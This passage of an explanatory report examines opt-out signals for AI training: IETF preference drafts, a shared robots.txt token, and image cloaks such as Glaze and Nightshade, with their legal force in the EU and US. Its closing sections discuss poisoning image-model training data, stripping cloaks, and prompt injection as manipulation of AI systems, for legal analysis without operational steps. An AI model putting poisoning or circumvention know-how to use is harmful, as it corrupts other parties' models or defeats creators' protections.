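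Google's workaround is to let site owners write crawler rules for Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. Google applies these rules to how it uses pages it has already fetched. Other companies have their own names and rules, so site owners have to keep up with a growing list.

### The IETF's categories of use

In early 2025 the IETF started a working group called AI Preferences, which is designing a common way for website owners to state which uses of their content they accept. It has adopted two drafts, one that defines the categories of use and one that explains how to attach a preference to a page. In a version of the second draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), an owner refuses AI training by adding the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or having the server send it with each page. Owners can allow a use, refuse it or state no preference.

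An earlier version of the IETF vocabulary had four categories: automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, and search. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has nearly settled its definition of AI training and provisionally agreed on one for search. It is still arguing about a broader category for uses of a finished model, such as grounding, where a model looks up web pages while answering a question. People who use PhotoGuard or ImageProtector worry about how finished models are used, so they do not yet have an agreed way to declare what they refuse.

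Martin Thomson, who co-wrote the draft on attaching preferences, explains in an undated post, *aipref update*, why search was hard to define. Search engines train AI models and use them to rank pages, so they can't guarantee a proper ranking to a site that refuses all AI processing. Microsoft suggested a preference that would govern only what people see. Under it, a search engine could process a page internally in any way, but could show only word-for-word excerpts with a link.

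Thomson also describes a category the group considered for producing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build others. The category would include tuned versions, but it was unclear whether it would cover LoRA, a tuning method that takes little compute. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters alone and adds a small set of new ones. Hobbyists often use it to imitate an artist's style, so a definition that left it out would not cover the use that Glaze is meant to prevent.

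The working group calls these statements "preferences" because developers may sometimes have good reason to override them. Its members have discussed exceptions for accessibility, research, archiving and finding illegal content. An assistant that described a picture to a blind user despite the owner's preference would fall under the accessibility exception.

### The shared training signal

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted his own proposal to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts a special token where the crawler's name would go. Kelley's example is:

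```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This owner refuses AI training on everything except the press kit. Kelley's proposed format has a practical advantage over the working group's new Content-Usage line. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, and Kelley's format uses only lines it already recognises.

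The signal covers less than its name may suggest. Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, reports that Kelley's draft defines training as using a work to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Under that definition, a company could train a face recogniser on the site's portraits without going against the owner's stated preference. The signal also applies only to how pages are used, so a crawler that honours it may still copy them. An owner who already blocks all crawlers with an asterisk has stated no preference about training, because the asterisk does not match the new token.

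None of the four companies had announced a finished implementation by late November. Google stated on 30 October that it intends to support the signal, in its *Changelog* (2026) of changes to its crawler documentation, but no entry up to 24 November records that support has started. The table combines the companies' announcements as described by Sasson and by Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

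| Company | When it will honour the signal | Effect on other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Owners decide about grounding separately, page by page |
| Google | "Early 2027" | Google also stops using the site for grounding in Gemini, unless the owner has written a rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for OpenAI's crawlers still apply |
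| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | Not announced |

So the same line has different effects at different companies. A painter may want Gemini to consult her website when someone asks about her exhibitions, but not want Google to train on her paintings. Google-Extended covers both uses, and according to Sasson, Google's documentation describes no way to refuse one and allow the other. Microsoft lets her choose separately for each use.

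Microsoft's change also puts some existing refusals at risk. Some site owners now use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit what Microsoft's AI does with their pages. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. If it detects a new preference anywhere on a site before then, it will start ignoring the old tags on every page of that site. An owner who updates a few pages first would unintentionally withdraw the refusal from all the others.

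The proposal does not force companies to comply, whatever the law may require. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the arrangement as a "voluntary effort". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has not committed to it.

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, objects that Kelley's draft may become the standard in practice if the largest AI and search companies all support it, whatever the working group decides. The draft has no official status. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, which receives over 1,000 from individuals each year. Cooper also criticises the signal for lacking a setting for search, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market and could have made it easy to accept search and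 refuse training. She adds that the industry has shifted its attention to what models do at run time, which the signal doesn't cover.

The missing search setting matters less to the painter than to a news publisher. The painter can refuse training and still appear in Google and Bing results, because neither company will remove a site for using the signal. A publisher who wants to refuse every use except search cannot say so with Kelley's token. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, offers a rival format with separate settings for search, training and AI input. But specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* notes that most crawlers ignore this format and that the October promises do not apply to it.

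Abu-Fadel also quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards. Springer objects that Kelley's draft treats training as permitted unless an owner opts out. Strictly, an owner who doesn't use the token has stated no preference. But a developer who believes it needs no permission will train on the owner's pages anyway, so the result for the owner is the same as if the draft permitted training by default.

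### Signals attached to a place and signals attached to a work

An artist who posts on somebody else's website usually can't edit its robots.txt. The site's administrator may not let her express a preference at all, as participants in the 2024 workshop pointed out. Knodel and Hingle therefore want artists to be able to attach signals to the work itself. There are three main ways to do this:

- **A metadata tag** is a line of text stored inside the file but outside the picture.
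- **Content credentials** are a digitally signed record, usually inside the file, of where a picture came from and how people have edited it. They can include a statement about AI training.
- **A registry** is a database of works and their owners' wishes. It stores a fingerprint of each picture, a short code computed from how the picture looks, so that a developer can search for a match.

Suppose the painter uses all three for a Glazed picture on her own website, where her robots.txt refuses AI training. An admirer saves the picture and uploads it to a social network. Her robots.txt doesn't apply to that copy, because it is on the network's servers. If the network permits training, a developer learns nothing about what she wants. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the preference came from the server.

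The network may also strip the metadata, which removes the tag and the credentials. This is common because it makes files smaller and protects users' privacy. Some credential systems keep a second copy of the credentials online and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint, so they work more like a registry. The painter's registry entry still matches the picture. The cloak may also have survived so far, although compression removes much of the protection from some cloaks, such as Mist.

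Somebody else then takes a screenshot of the post. The new file contains only what the screen displayed, so any remaining metadata is gone. If the screen showed a smaller version of the picture, some of the cloak's fine detail has blurred together. Finally, a third person crops the screenshot to show just one figure. A fingerprint of the whole painting may no longer match, and the part of the cloak that remains may no longer work.

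| Signal | Reposted | Then screenshotted | Then cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painter's robots.txt | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Metadata tag | Often lost | Lost | Lost |
| Content credentials in the file | Often lost | Lost | Lost |
| Registry entry | Survives | Probably survives | May fail after a heavy crop |
| Glaze | Survives, according to its makers | May weaken | Partly survives |

The signals that state a refusal most clearly are the easiest to lose, while a cloak in an image's pixels lasts longer but conveys less. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes software's ability to find a preference from its ability to interpret it. A detector can find a cloak, but it can't determine from the pixels whether the painter refuses all training or only imitations of her style.

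Registries look like the best compromise, since they can store a precise opt-out statement and be used to identify a picture that has lost its metadata. They already work for commercial music and photography, but workshop participants reported that using them across the whole internet had been problematic. The painter would also have to know that the registry exists, and every developer would have to consult it.

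### Whether crawlers comply

The most recent figures come from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI companies' visits to publishers' websites. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers belonging to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt.

That share is weak evidence that the crawlers ignore robots.txt, because a crawler can fetch the file once and then follow it while copying thousands of pages. Of 1 billion requests, 0.15% is 1.5 million. If the firm tracked 50 sites, that comes to about 1,000 requests for robots.txt per site per day. The figures do not show whether the crawlers then obeyed the files.

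*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, the 2024 study that surveyed artists about how they protect their work, also tested crawlers and found that most AI crawlers from large companies respected robots.txt. Thomson likewise writes that most crawlers do, and suggests that AI companies have a shared interest in respecting it, because if one company ignored it, more sites would start to block crawlers outright, which would hurt its competitors too. However, participants in the 2024 workshop said blocking was already increasing, mainly because publishers didn't trust AI companies.

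A company can also obey robots.txt with its own crawler but still get the same pages from someone else. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a firm that represents online publishers, told Digiday that the companies behind the October signal had not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. He called the signal "window dressing", though he thought it had some value as one more tool.

### Cara and ArtStation

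The photographer Zhang Jingna founded Cara, a social network for artists that has 1.5 million registered users. Its pages carry NoAI tags, which signal that AI developers should not use the images. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that people scraped Cara three times in August 2026 despite the tags.

The first scraper, nicknamed Heft, took more than 12 million images and cost Zhang a few thousand dollars in server fees. He had thought it acceptable to take the pictures, but apologised and took the data down after he saw how hurt the artists were. By then he had inspired an imitator with no scraping experience, who used generative AI to scrape images and published them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The images were still there on 25 August, despite many takedown requests. Zhang had revealed a third scrape on 22 August.

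These scrapers were individuals, so the case is no evidence of how OpenAI or Google treats NoAI tags. Cara warns users that the tags won't deter unethical scrapers. But careful developers can also end up training on images that such scrapers take, because somebody who downloads the dataset from Hugging Face never visits Cara's pages and may not know that they carried tags. Heft's change of mind suggests that some people will respect a refusal once they understand that it comes from real artists, but he hadn't understood this from the tags alone.

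The following month, ArtStation, the portfolio website where Hönig and his co-authors found their contemporary artists, began making protection against AI training the default, as Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners*. KitBash, a company that runs platforms for 3D art, made the change after buying the site from Epic Games in August. Artists' reactions on social media ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", and Plunkett expects that scrapers have already copied the site many times over the past three years.

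A default is weaker evidence of what an artist wants than a setting she chose herself, so a developer might argue that ArtStation's tags reflect the company's wishes and not the artists'. But under the old default, a missing tag didn't show that an artist agreed to training either. The new default puts the burden of changing the setting on artists who welcome AI training instead of on those who object or have never looked at the settings.

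### Why outsiders can rarely check

An owner who uses robots.txt to ask GPTBot to skip certain pages can check her server's records to see whether it requested them, though this catches only crawlers that identify themselves honestly. She can't check compliance with a signal about use, such as Kelley's, in the same way. A crawler that honours the signal may still fetch the page, so the records look the same whether or not the company later trains on it.

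The owner could study what the finished model produces, but a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggests that she may learn little. They developed a way to remove particular training examples from an image model and found that as the training set grows, the connection between the training data and the model's output becomes harder to establish. MIT News' *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, a summary of a Gizmodo article from August 2026, says a direct link between a model's pictures and an artist's body of work is "impossible" to draw. MIT's own headline more cautiously says that generated images "often" can't be traced to training data.

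Suppose a model trained on a billion pictures generates a harbour in the painter's style. If it would have generated almost the same harbour without training on her paintings, the picture isn't proof that the developer used them. The problem should be smaller when somebody fine-tunes a model on 20 works by one artist, because each work then has much more influence on the model.

The study is about what caused a particular output, which is harder to determine than whether a picture was in the training set. A company's own records could show whether it was, but outsiders don't normally see them. Artists could also plant marks designed to show up in a model's output, as SIREN does, but an ordinary image editor can remove nearly all of these marks.

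Participants in the 2024 workshop said the biggest reason for distrust was that there was no way to monitor compliance. Yet they broadly agreed that IETF work on enforcement or auditing would not be useful, at least at first. The companies will probably start honouring the October signal before outsiders can check whether they do.

### Whether declared opt-outs make cloaks unnecessary

Declared opt-outs have advantages over cloaks. An artist can add one in a minute without spoiling her picture, and she can specify which use she refuses. Opt-outs don't damage models, and developers can read them without a detector that also flags uncloaked photographs. If everyone honoured declared opt-outs, few artists would spend hours cloaking their work.

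The usual reply is that people cloak their work because AI developers ignore declarations, a complaint that Zhao and the makers of ShieldFont both make. This reply is weakest when the artist is worried about the large companies' own crawlers, most of which seem to follow robots.txt, and it will be weaker still if these companies keep their October promises. It is stronger for companies that buy data from scrapers. It is strongest for people like Cara's scrapers or a hobbyist who copies one artist's style, because they have promised nothing and a tag does not block them.

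Declared opt-outs could replace Nightshade sooner than they could replace Glaze. A company that leaves out every work whose owner has opted out will rarely encounter images poisoned with Nightshade, but no signal in robots.txt will stop someone who saves 20 pictures by hand to mimic an artist's style.

A widely accepted signal could even hurt artists who rely on cloaks alone, because a developer might argue that anyone who objected to training would have used the signal. But an artist on a platform that offers no opt-out can't use it, since the platform's administrator controls the site's robots.txt. If she has cloaked her picture, the cloak is better evidence of what she wants than that file is.

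## The legal force of cloaks and opt-outs

A painter who relies on a cloak might ask a court to treat it as a valid refusal of AI training, or to stop anyone from removing it. No court seems to have ruled on either request for Glaze, Nightshade or a similar tool, and there is little legal writing about these tools. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024), a post for a Fordham University law journal, recommends them mainly for peace of mind until stricter rules on training data arrive. But judges have ruled on website terms, robots.txt files and barriers against scrapers, and their reasoning suggests that both requests would fail for most cloaks.

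### Reserving a work under EU law

Article 4 of the European Union's Directive 2019/790 lets anyone, including companies, copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4(3), the permission does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a two-part commentary, EU courts have so far consistently treated AI training as a form of text and data mining. Developers may therefore train on a public picture until the rightholder objects in a form that the law accepts.

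Her objection doesn't bind everyone. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of that.

The leading case on these rules is Kneschke v LAION. In 2021 LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. It used a trained model to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use banned automated programs from downloading or scraping its content, but did not mention data mining. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

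LG Hamburg's *Urteil vom 27.09.2024* (2024), the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment, dismissed Kneschke's claim because the court considered LAION's work scientific research. The court also suggested in passing that the agency's terms might be machine-readable, since language models can process ordinary prose. Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The appeal court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two independent reasons: LAION's work was research, and Article 4 covered it anyway because the terms were not machine-readable.

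That judgment isn't final. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reprints the Federal Court of Justice's announcement that it would hear a further appeal, and Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported on the hearing on 3 September. The court will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

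### Whether a cloak could count as a reservation

The Hamburg appeal court considers a reservation machine-readable only if software can interpret it and automatically leave the work out. A cloak partly meets this test, because a developer's software can discard whatever a detector flags. But the court also considers what technology could do at the time of copying, which for Kneschke's photo was late 2021, before language models that could understand terms of use were widespread. Someone who copied a Glazed picture in 2023 could likewise argue that nobody had published a reliable detector. That argument has been weaker since LightShed appeared in 2025, although its developers share the code only with researchers.

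ECIJA's *The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg strengthens the European model* adds that the claimant must prove that the reservation was machine-readable at the time. A painter would therefore need evidence that software could have detected her cloak when somebody copied the picture, and few artists could pay for an expert to establish that.

The word "expressly" is a bigger obstacle. The agency's terms covered data mining without naming it, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains. The appeal court objected that software would have had to understand the text to recognize that data mining was covered. A cloak gives software even less information, since it contains no words and doesn't specify which use the owner refuses.

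In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues suggest that Glazing a picture likely counts as an explicit opt-out. This is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg ruling. A Glazed picture is good evidence of what the painter wants, but Article 4(3) requires her to express it.

Other national courts have set different standards, in cases that did not concern AI training. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was more lenient and accepted a ban on scraping or data mining written on an ordinary web page, though its ruling helps only owners who state their refusal in words.

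A cloak could become a reservation if its makers gave it a fixed meaning. The Glaze Project could, for example, add the same hidden mark to every Glazed picture, announce that the mark reserves the right to text and data mining, and give developers a free program that reads it. In Anti-Tamper Perturbation, a service decodes a message from the cloaked picture, which shows that a file can carry both a mark and a cloak. The mark would then reserve the right, and the cloak would protect the picture from people who ignore the law.

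Until then, an artist is better off pairing her cloak with a declared opt-out. If she follows the Nightshade team's advice not to label treated pictures, and declares no opt-out elsewhere, she gives up a legal refusal in order to keep the poison effective.

The Hamburg court treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to market his pictures. An artist on ArtStation might similarly benefit from the site's default protection, even if she has never opened the settings. But ArtStation displays portfolios and doesn't necessarily act as an artist's agent, so a court could decide differently.

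### The code of practice and the list of protocols

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy, and in particular to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. This doesn't oblige them to run a cloak detector unless a cloak counts as a reservation.

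Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet this duty. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission has approved the code as adequate. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to following robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable protocols. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

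The code leaves open which other protocols count, so the Commission asked for views. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols...*, the consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The Commission was then to publish a list of generally agreed solutions, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act’s Copyright Provisions*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* says the aim was to find protocols that are technically feasible and broadly accepted.

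Existing protocols include TDMRep, a format made for reservations under Article 4(3), and C2PA, the standard behind many content credentials. Cloaks would have trouble qualifying alongside them because their makers change them whenever someone breaks them, and a standard has to stay the same long enough for developers to build software around it.

A registry might reach more artists. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a study for the Commission found that opt-outs could work better with technology that recognises content after people have shared, reformatted or renamed it. Such technology would address the painter's problem with reposts and screenshots without requiring a detectable perturbation.

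### Removing a cloak in the EU

Even if a cloak isn't a valid refusal, removing it might be unlawful. Article 6 of Directive 2001/29 requires EU countries to forbid the circumvention of effective technological measures. An owner who wanted to use it against someone who had stripped a cloak would have to establish that:

- the cloak's normal purpose is to prevent or restrict acts that the rightholder hasn't authorised
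- the owner controls use of the work through access control or a protection process, such as encryption, scrambling or "other transformation of the work"
- the process achieves its protective objective
- the person who removed the cloak knew they were circumventing it, or had reasonable grounds to know

The phrase "other transformation" fits a cloak well. But in Nintendo v PC Box (2014), the EU's Court of Justice limited the protection to measures against acts that require permission under copyright law, such as copying. Glaze aims to prevent style mimicry, and according to LightShed's website, copyright protects specific expression rather than style. Tuning a model on a painting involves copying it, but Glaze doesn't stop anyone from saving the file; it only makes the copy less useful. A court would have to decide whether making a copy less useful counts as restricting copying.

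The legal case for PhotoGuard is stronger. An edited photograph usually reproduces much of the original, so a cloak that prevents editing protects something copyright covers. But the photographer normally owns the copyright, so the woman in the picture may have no claim under these rules unless she took it herself.

A developer could also dispute a measure's effectiveness. A measure doesn't have to be unbreakable, since a law against breaking it would then be pointless. But the developer could point out that in Hönig's study, Glaze failed to prevent some convincing imitations even before anyone had tried to remove it.

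The knowledge requirement separates deliberate from incidental removal. A website that compresses every upload, unaware that some pictures are cloaked, would not break the rule. A developer who runs a detector and purifies the flagged pictures would meet this requirement, whatever a court decided about the other requirements. The definition also matters under the code of practice, because signatories promise not to circumvent effective technological measures when they crawl the web.

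### Robots.txt and access controls in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* distinguishes access controls, such as the password on a music service, from copy controls, which protect rights such as the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Section 1201 of American copyright law bans people from circumventing access controls but not copy controls, although what someone does with a work after circumventing a copy control may infringe copyright. It also bans trade in tools designed mainly to defeat either kind.

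Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) reports that by May 2026, more than twenty lawsuits had used section 1201 against scrapers of YouTube videos and other web data. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and IGN, tried to use the section to enforce robots.txt, alleging that OpenAI's crawler had copied its pages despite instructions to stay away. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", in a passage quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog.

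Ziff Davis then asked to add more detail about OpenAI's conduct. Three days later, Judge Stein (2025) refused in *Opinion & Order* because the new allegations would make no difference. An access control must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can access the work, but a robots.txt file affects only crawlers whose makers have chosen to obey it.

The ruling doesn't give companies general permission to ignore robots.txt. As noted on Eric Goldman's blog, it concerns only section 1201 and leaves open whether the files have force under other laws, such as trespass law. According to *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), Ziff Davis could continue with other claims, including one for contributory copyright infringement.

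Two decisions from 2026 deal with stronger barriers. In one, record companies accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of downloading their recordings from YouTube by getting around a regularly changing code that encrypts the addresses of YouTube's media files. Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed the companies to add a claim under section 1201. He rejected the argument that free streaming by itself proves that the code doesn't control access, but left open whether it does until the parties establish how the technology works.

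Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a dispute over SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated visitors away from search results. SerpApi sells a scraping tool that allegedly evades SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and the AI company Perplexity allegedly used it to collect Reddit posts. The court let most of Reddit's claims under section 1201 proceed.

| Measure | Effect on a scraper that ignores it or fails to defeat it | Decision under section 1201 |
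|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | None | Not an access control |
| YouTube's changing code | The scraper can't find the media file | May be an access control |
| SearchGuard | The scraper can't open the search results | Qualifies as an access control on the facts alleged |
| Glaze | The scraper gets the picture, but a model tuned on it may learn the wrong style | No known decision |

The Reddit decision contains the best argument for treating a cloak as an access control. SerpApi and Perplexity objected that a measure can't control access if people can see the same content. The court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door with face recognition that opens for residents but not for visitors. Glaze similarly lets people see a picture while making it harder for a model to learn from it.

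But SearchGuard keeps scrapers from getting the content at all, whereas a scraper can download every pixel of a Glazed picture that the painter published, without a key or permission. Saylor cites an earlier court's comparison with a house, where a lock on the back door doesn't control access if the front door has none. A court that considers the picture itself to be the protected work would probably conclude that Glaze doesn't control access to it. The painter would have to persuade the court that "access" includes a model's ability to learn the style correctly.

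If she succeeded, purification would be easy to classify as circumvention, because the legal definition includes removing or impairing a measure. If a court instead treated Glaze as a copy control, a company that wrote its own program to strip cloaks and kept it private would not violate section 1201, but someone who distributed such a program might. Oddly, LightShed's makers could then be at greater risk than a company that quietly copied their method. Noisy upscaling tools would be safer to distribute, because people also use them to improve ordinary pictures.

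Glaze might not be a copy control either. The definition, reproduced in Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen*, covers measures that limit the exercise of a copyright owner's right, and nobody has a copyright in a style. In 2023, Shan and colleagues raised the possibility that section 1201 applies to attempts to remove Glaze, but left the question open.

A metadata tag may have more legal protection than a cloak. Section 1202 forbids people to remove information such as the owner's name or the terms of use if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright or conceal an infringement. A tag that reads "no AI training" could count as terms of use, but a cloak's perturbation contains no terms.

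The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3), under which an owner's opt-out can make training unlawful. If training on a picture is fair use, the developer doesn't need the owner's permission, so refusing it with a tag or a cloak doesn't make the training infringing. Otherwise, the developer needs permission even if the owner has never objected.

### What a cloaked face requires of its recipient

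Someone who cloaks a portrait of herself can also use data protection law, even if someone else owns the copyright. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of an identifiable person is personal data. If a company relies on its own legitimate interests to process the photo, Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. Under Article 21(5), people who use online services may object "by automated means using technical specifications".

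A Fawkes cloak doesn't fit this provision well. No technical specification defines it as an objection, and it doesn't include reasons for objecting. A company that finds the portrait online may not know who is in it. Anyone who wants to be sure her objection counts should write to the company as well.

The recipient's duties depend more on what it plans to do with the face. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned indiscriminately scraping photographs to build a face recognition database. The GDPR separately prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. European regulators have fined Clearview tens of millions of euros for its database, and none of those cases depended on anyone having cloaked a photo.

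A cloak could matter more when a company trains an image generator on portraits. To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to weigh them against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people in the photos. A detected cloak is evidence that the person pictured doesn't want or expect AI processing. She may not have formally objected, but a company that noticed the cloak and used the photo anyway would find its decision harder to defend.

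The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so it may offer little help to a woman whose acquaintance edits her photo at home and shows nobody the result. That changes if he posts it publicly.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track, a browser signal for refusing tracking automatically, had little legal force. Major browsers adopted it from around 2011. It sent the line "DNT: 1" with each request for a page, asking the website not to track the user. American law did not require websites to comply, although California made them disclose how they responded. Advertisers, privacy groups and browser makers couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer reflected users' choices. Most websites ignored it, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards,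 closed its working group on the signal in 2019.

Global Privacy Control followed in 2020 and works almost the same way, by sending the line "Sec-GPC: 1". By then, Californians had a legal right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid use of that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado and several other states have also made such signals binding. Colorado publishes a list of the signals that businesses must accept, much as the European Commission plans to do for opt-out protocols.

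| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control | October 2026 training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it refuses | Tracking, without an agreed definition | Sale or sharing of personal data | Training of generative AI |
| Legal duty to comply | None in the United States | In California, Colorado and several other states | None in the United States, but it could be a reservation in the EU |
| Whether outsiders can check | Partly, by watching what a page loads | Partly, by watching what a page loads | Rarely |

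A signal's technical form doesn't determine its legal force. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are nearly identical lines of text, but they had different effects, largely because Global Privacy Control arrived after lawmakers had created a right that people could use it to invoke. Its narrower and clearer meaning may also explain part of the difference.

A binding opt-out from AI training might not work as well as Global Privacy Control. A regulator can visit a website with Global Privacy Control switched on and see whether advertising trackers still load, but can't see from outside which pictures a company trains on. The signal also goes straight from a user's browser to the business that must obey it, whereas a cloaked picture may pass through several strangers before it reaches a developer.

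In a 2023 case against LinkedIn, the Regional Court of Berlin held that the Do Not Track signal was a valid objection under the GDPR. A voluntary signal can therefore gain legal force from an existing law, as long as a court can tell what the signal means, but courts can't yet tell what a cloak means.

### Whether poisoning risks liability

People who use Nightshade want it to damage models trained on their work without permission, so a developer might try to take legal action against them. In the United States, the most likely basis is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code or information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program.

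An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that manipulating an AI system can be a crime under the Act. Its examples include prompt injection, though it accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or legitimate security research. An artist who runs a program that its makers call "a poison attack" would struggle to deny intending some harm. But she has only put an altered picture on her own website. The picture does nothing to a developer's computer unless the developer copies it and chooses to train on it, whereas a prompt injection can make a running system act immediately.

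A developer would also have trouble proving that a painter's pictures damaged its model, because one painter's works can seldom corrupt a concept on their own. To show that hers contributed, the developer would have to reveal that it had trained on them, which could lead her to bring a copyright claim.

Schoettner (2026), in a set of seminar slides titled *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, observes that little has been written on whether poisoning is legal and points to section 303a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes people who unlawfully alter data or make it unusable. A painter who changes her own image file isn't altering anyone else's data, so a prosecutor would have to argue that she unlawfully altered the developer's model through the developer's own training process.

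Schoettner also cites Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against data poisoning where appropriate. The provision sets no penalty for artists, and many image generators aren't high-risk systems under the Act.

The risk increases when poisoning is organised or deceptive. Shan, Ding and colleagues suggest that film studios and game developers could use Nightshade and coordinate with other owners, and report that companies in several creative industries want to use it. A large company that poisons thousands of images is easier to link to the damage than a single painter, and has more money to pay for it.

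A person who adds poison to someone else's collection of medical scans can't claim to be protecting her own work, and the resulting errors could injure patients. If a photographer secretly poisoned her pictures before licensing them to a developer for training, the developer could sue her for breach of contract or fraud, and she couldn't argue that it should have asked permission.
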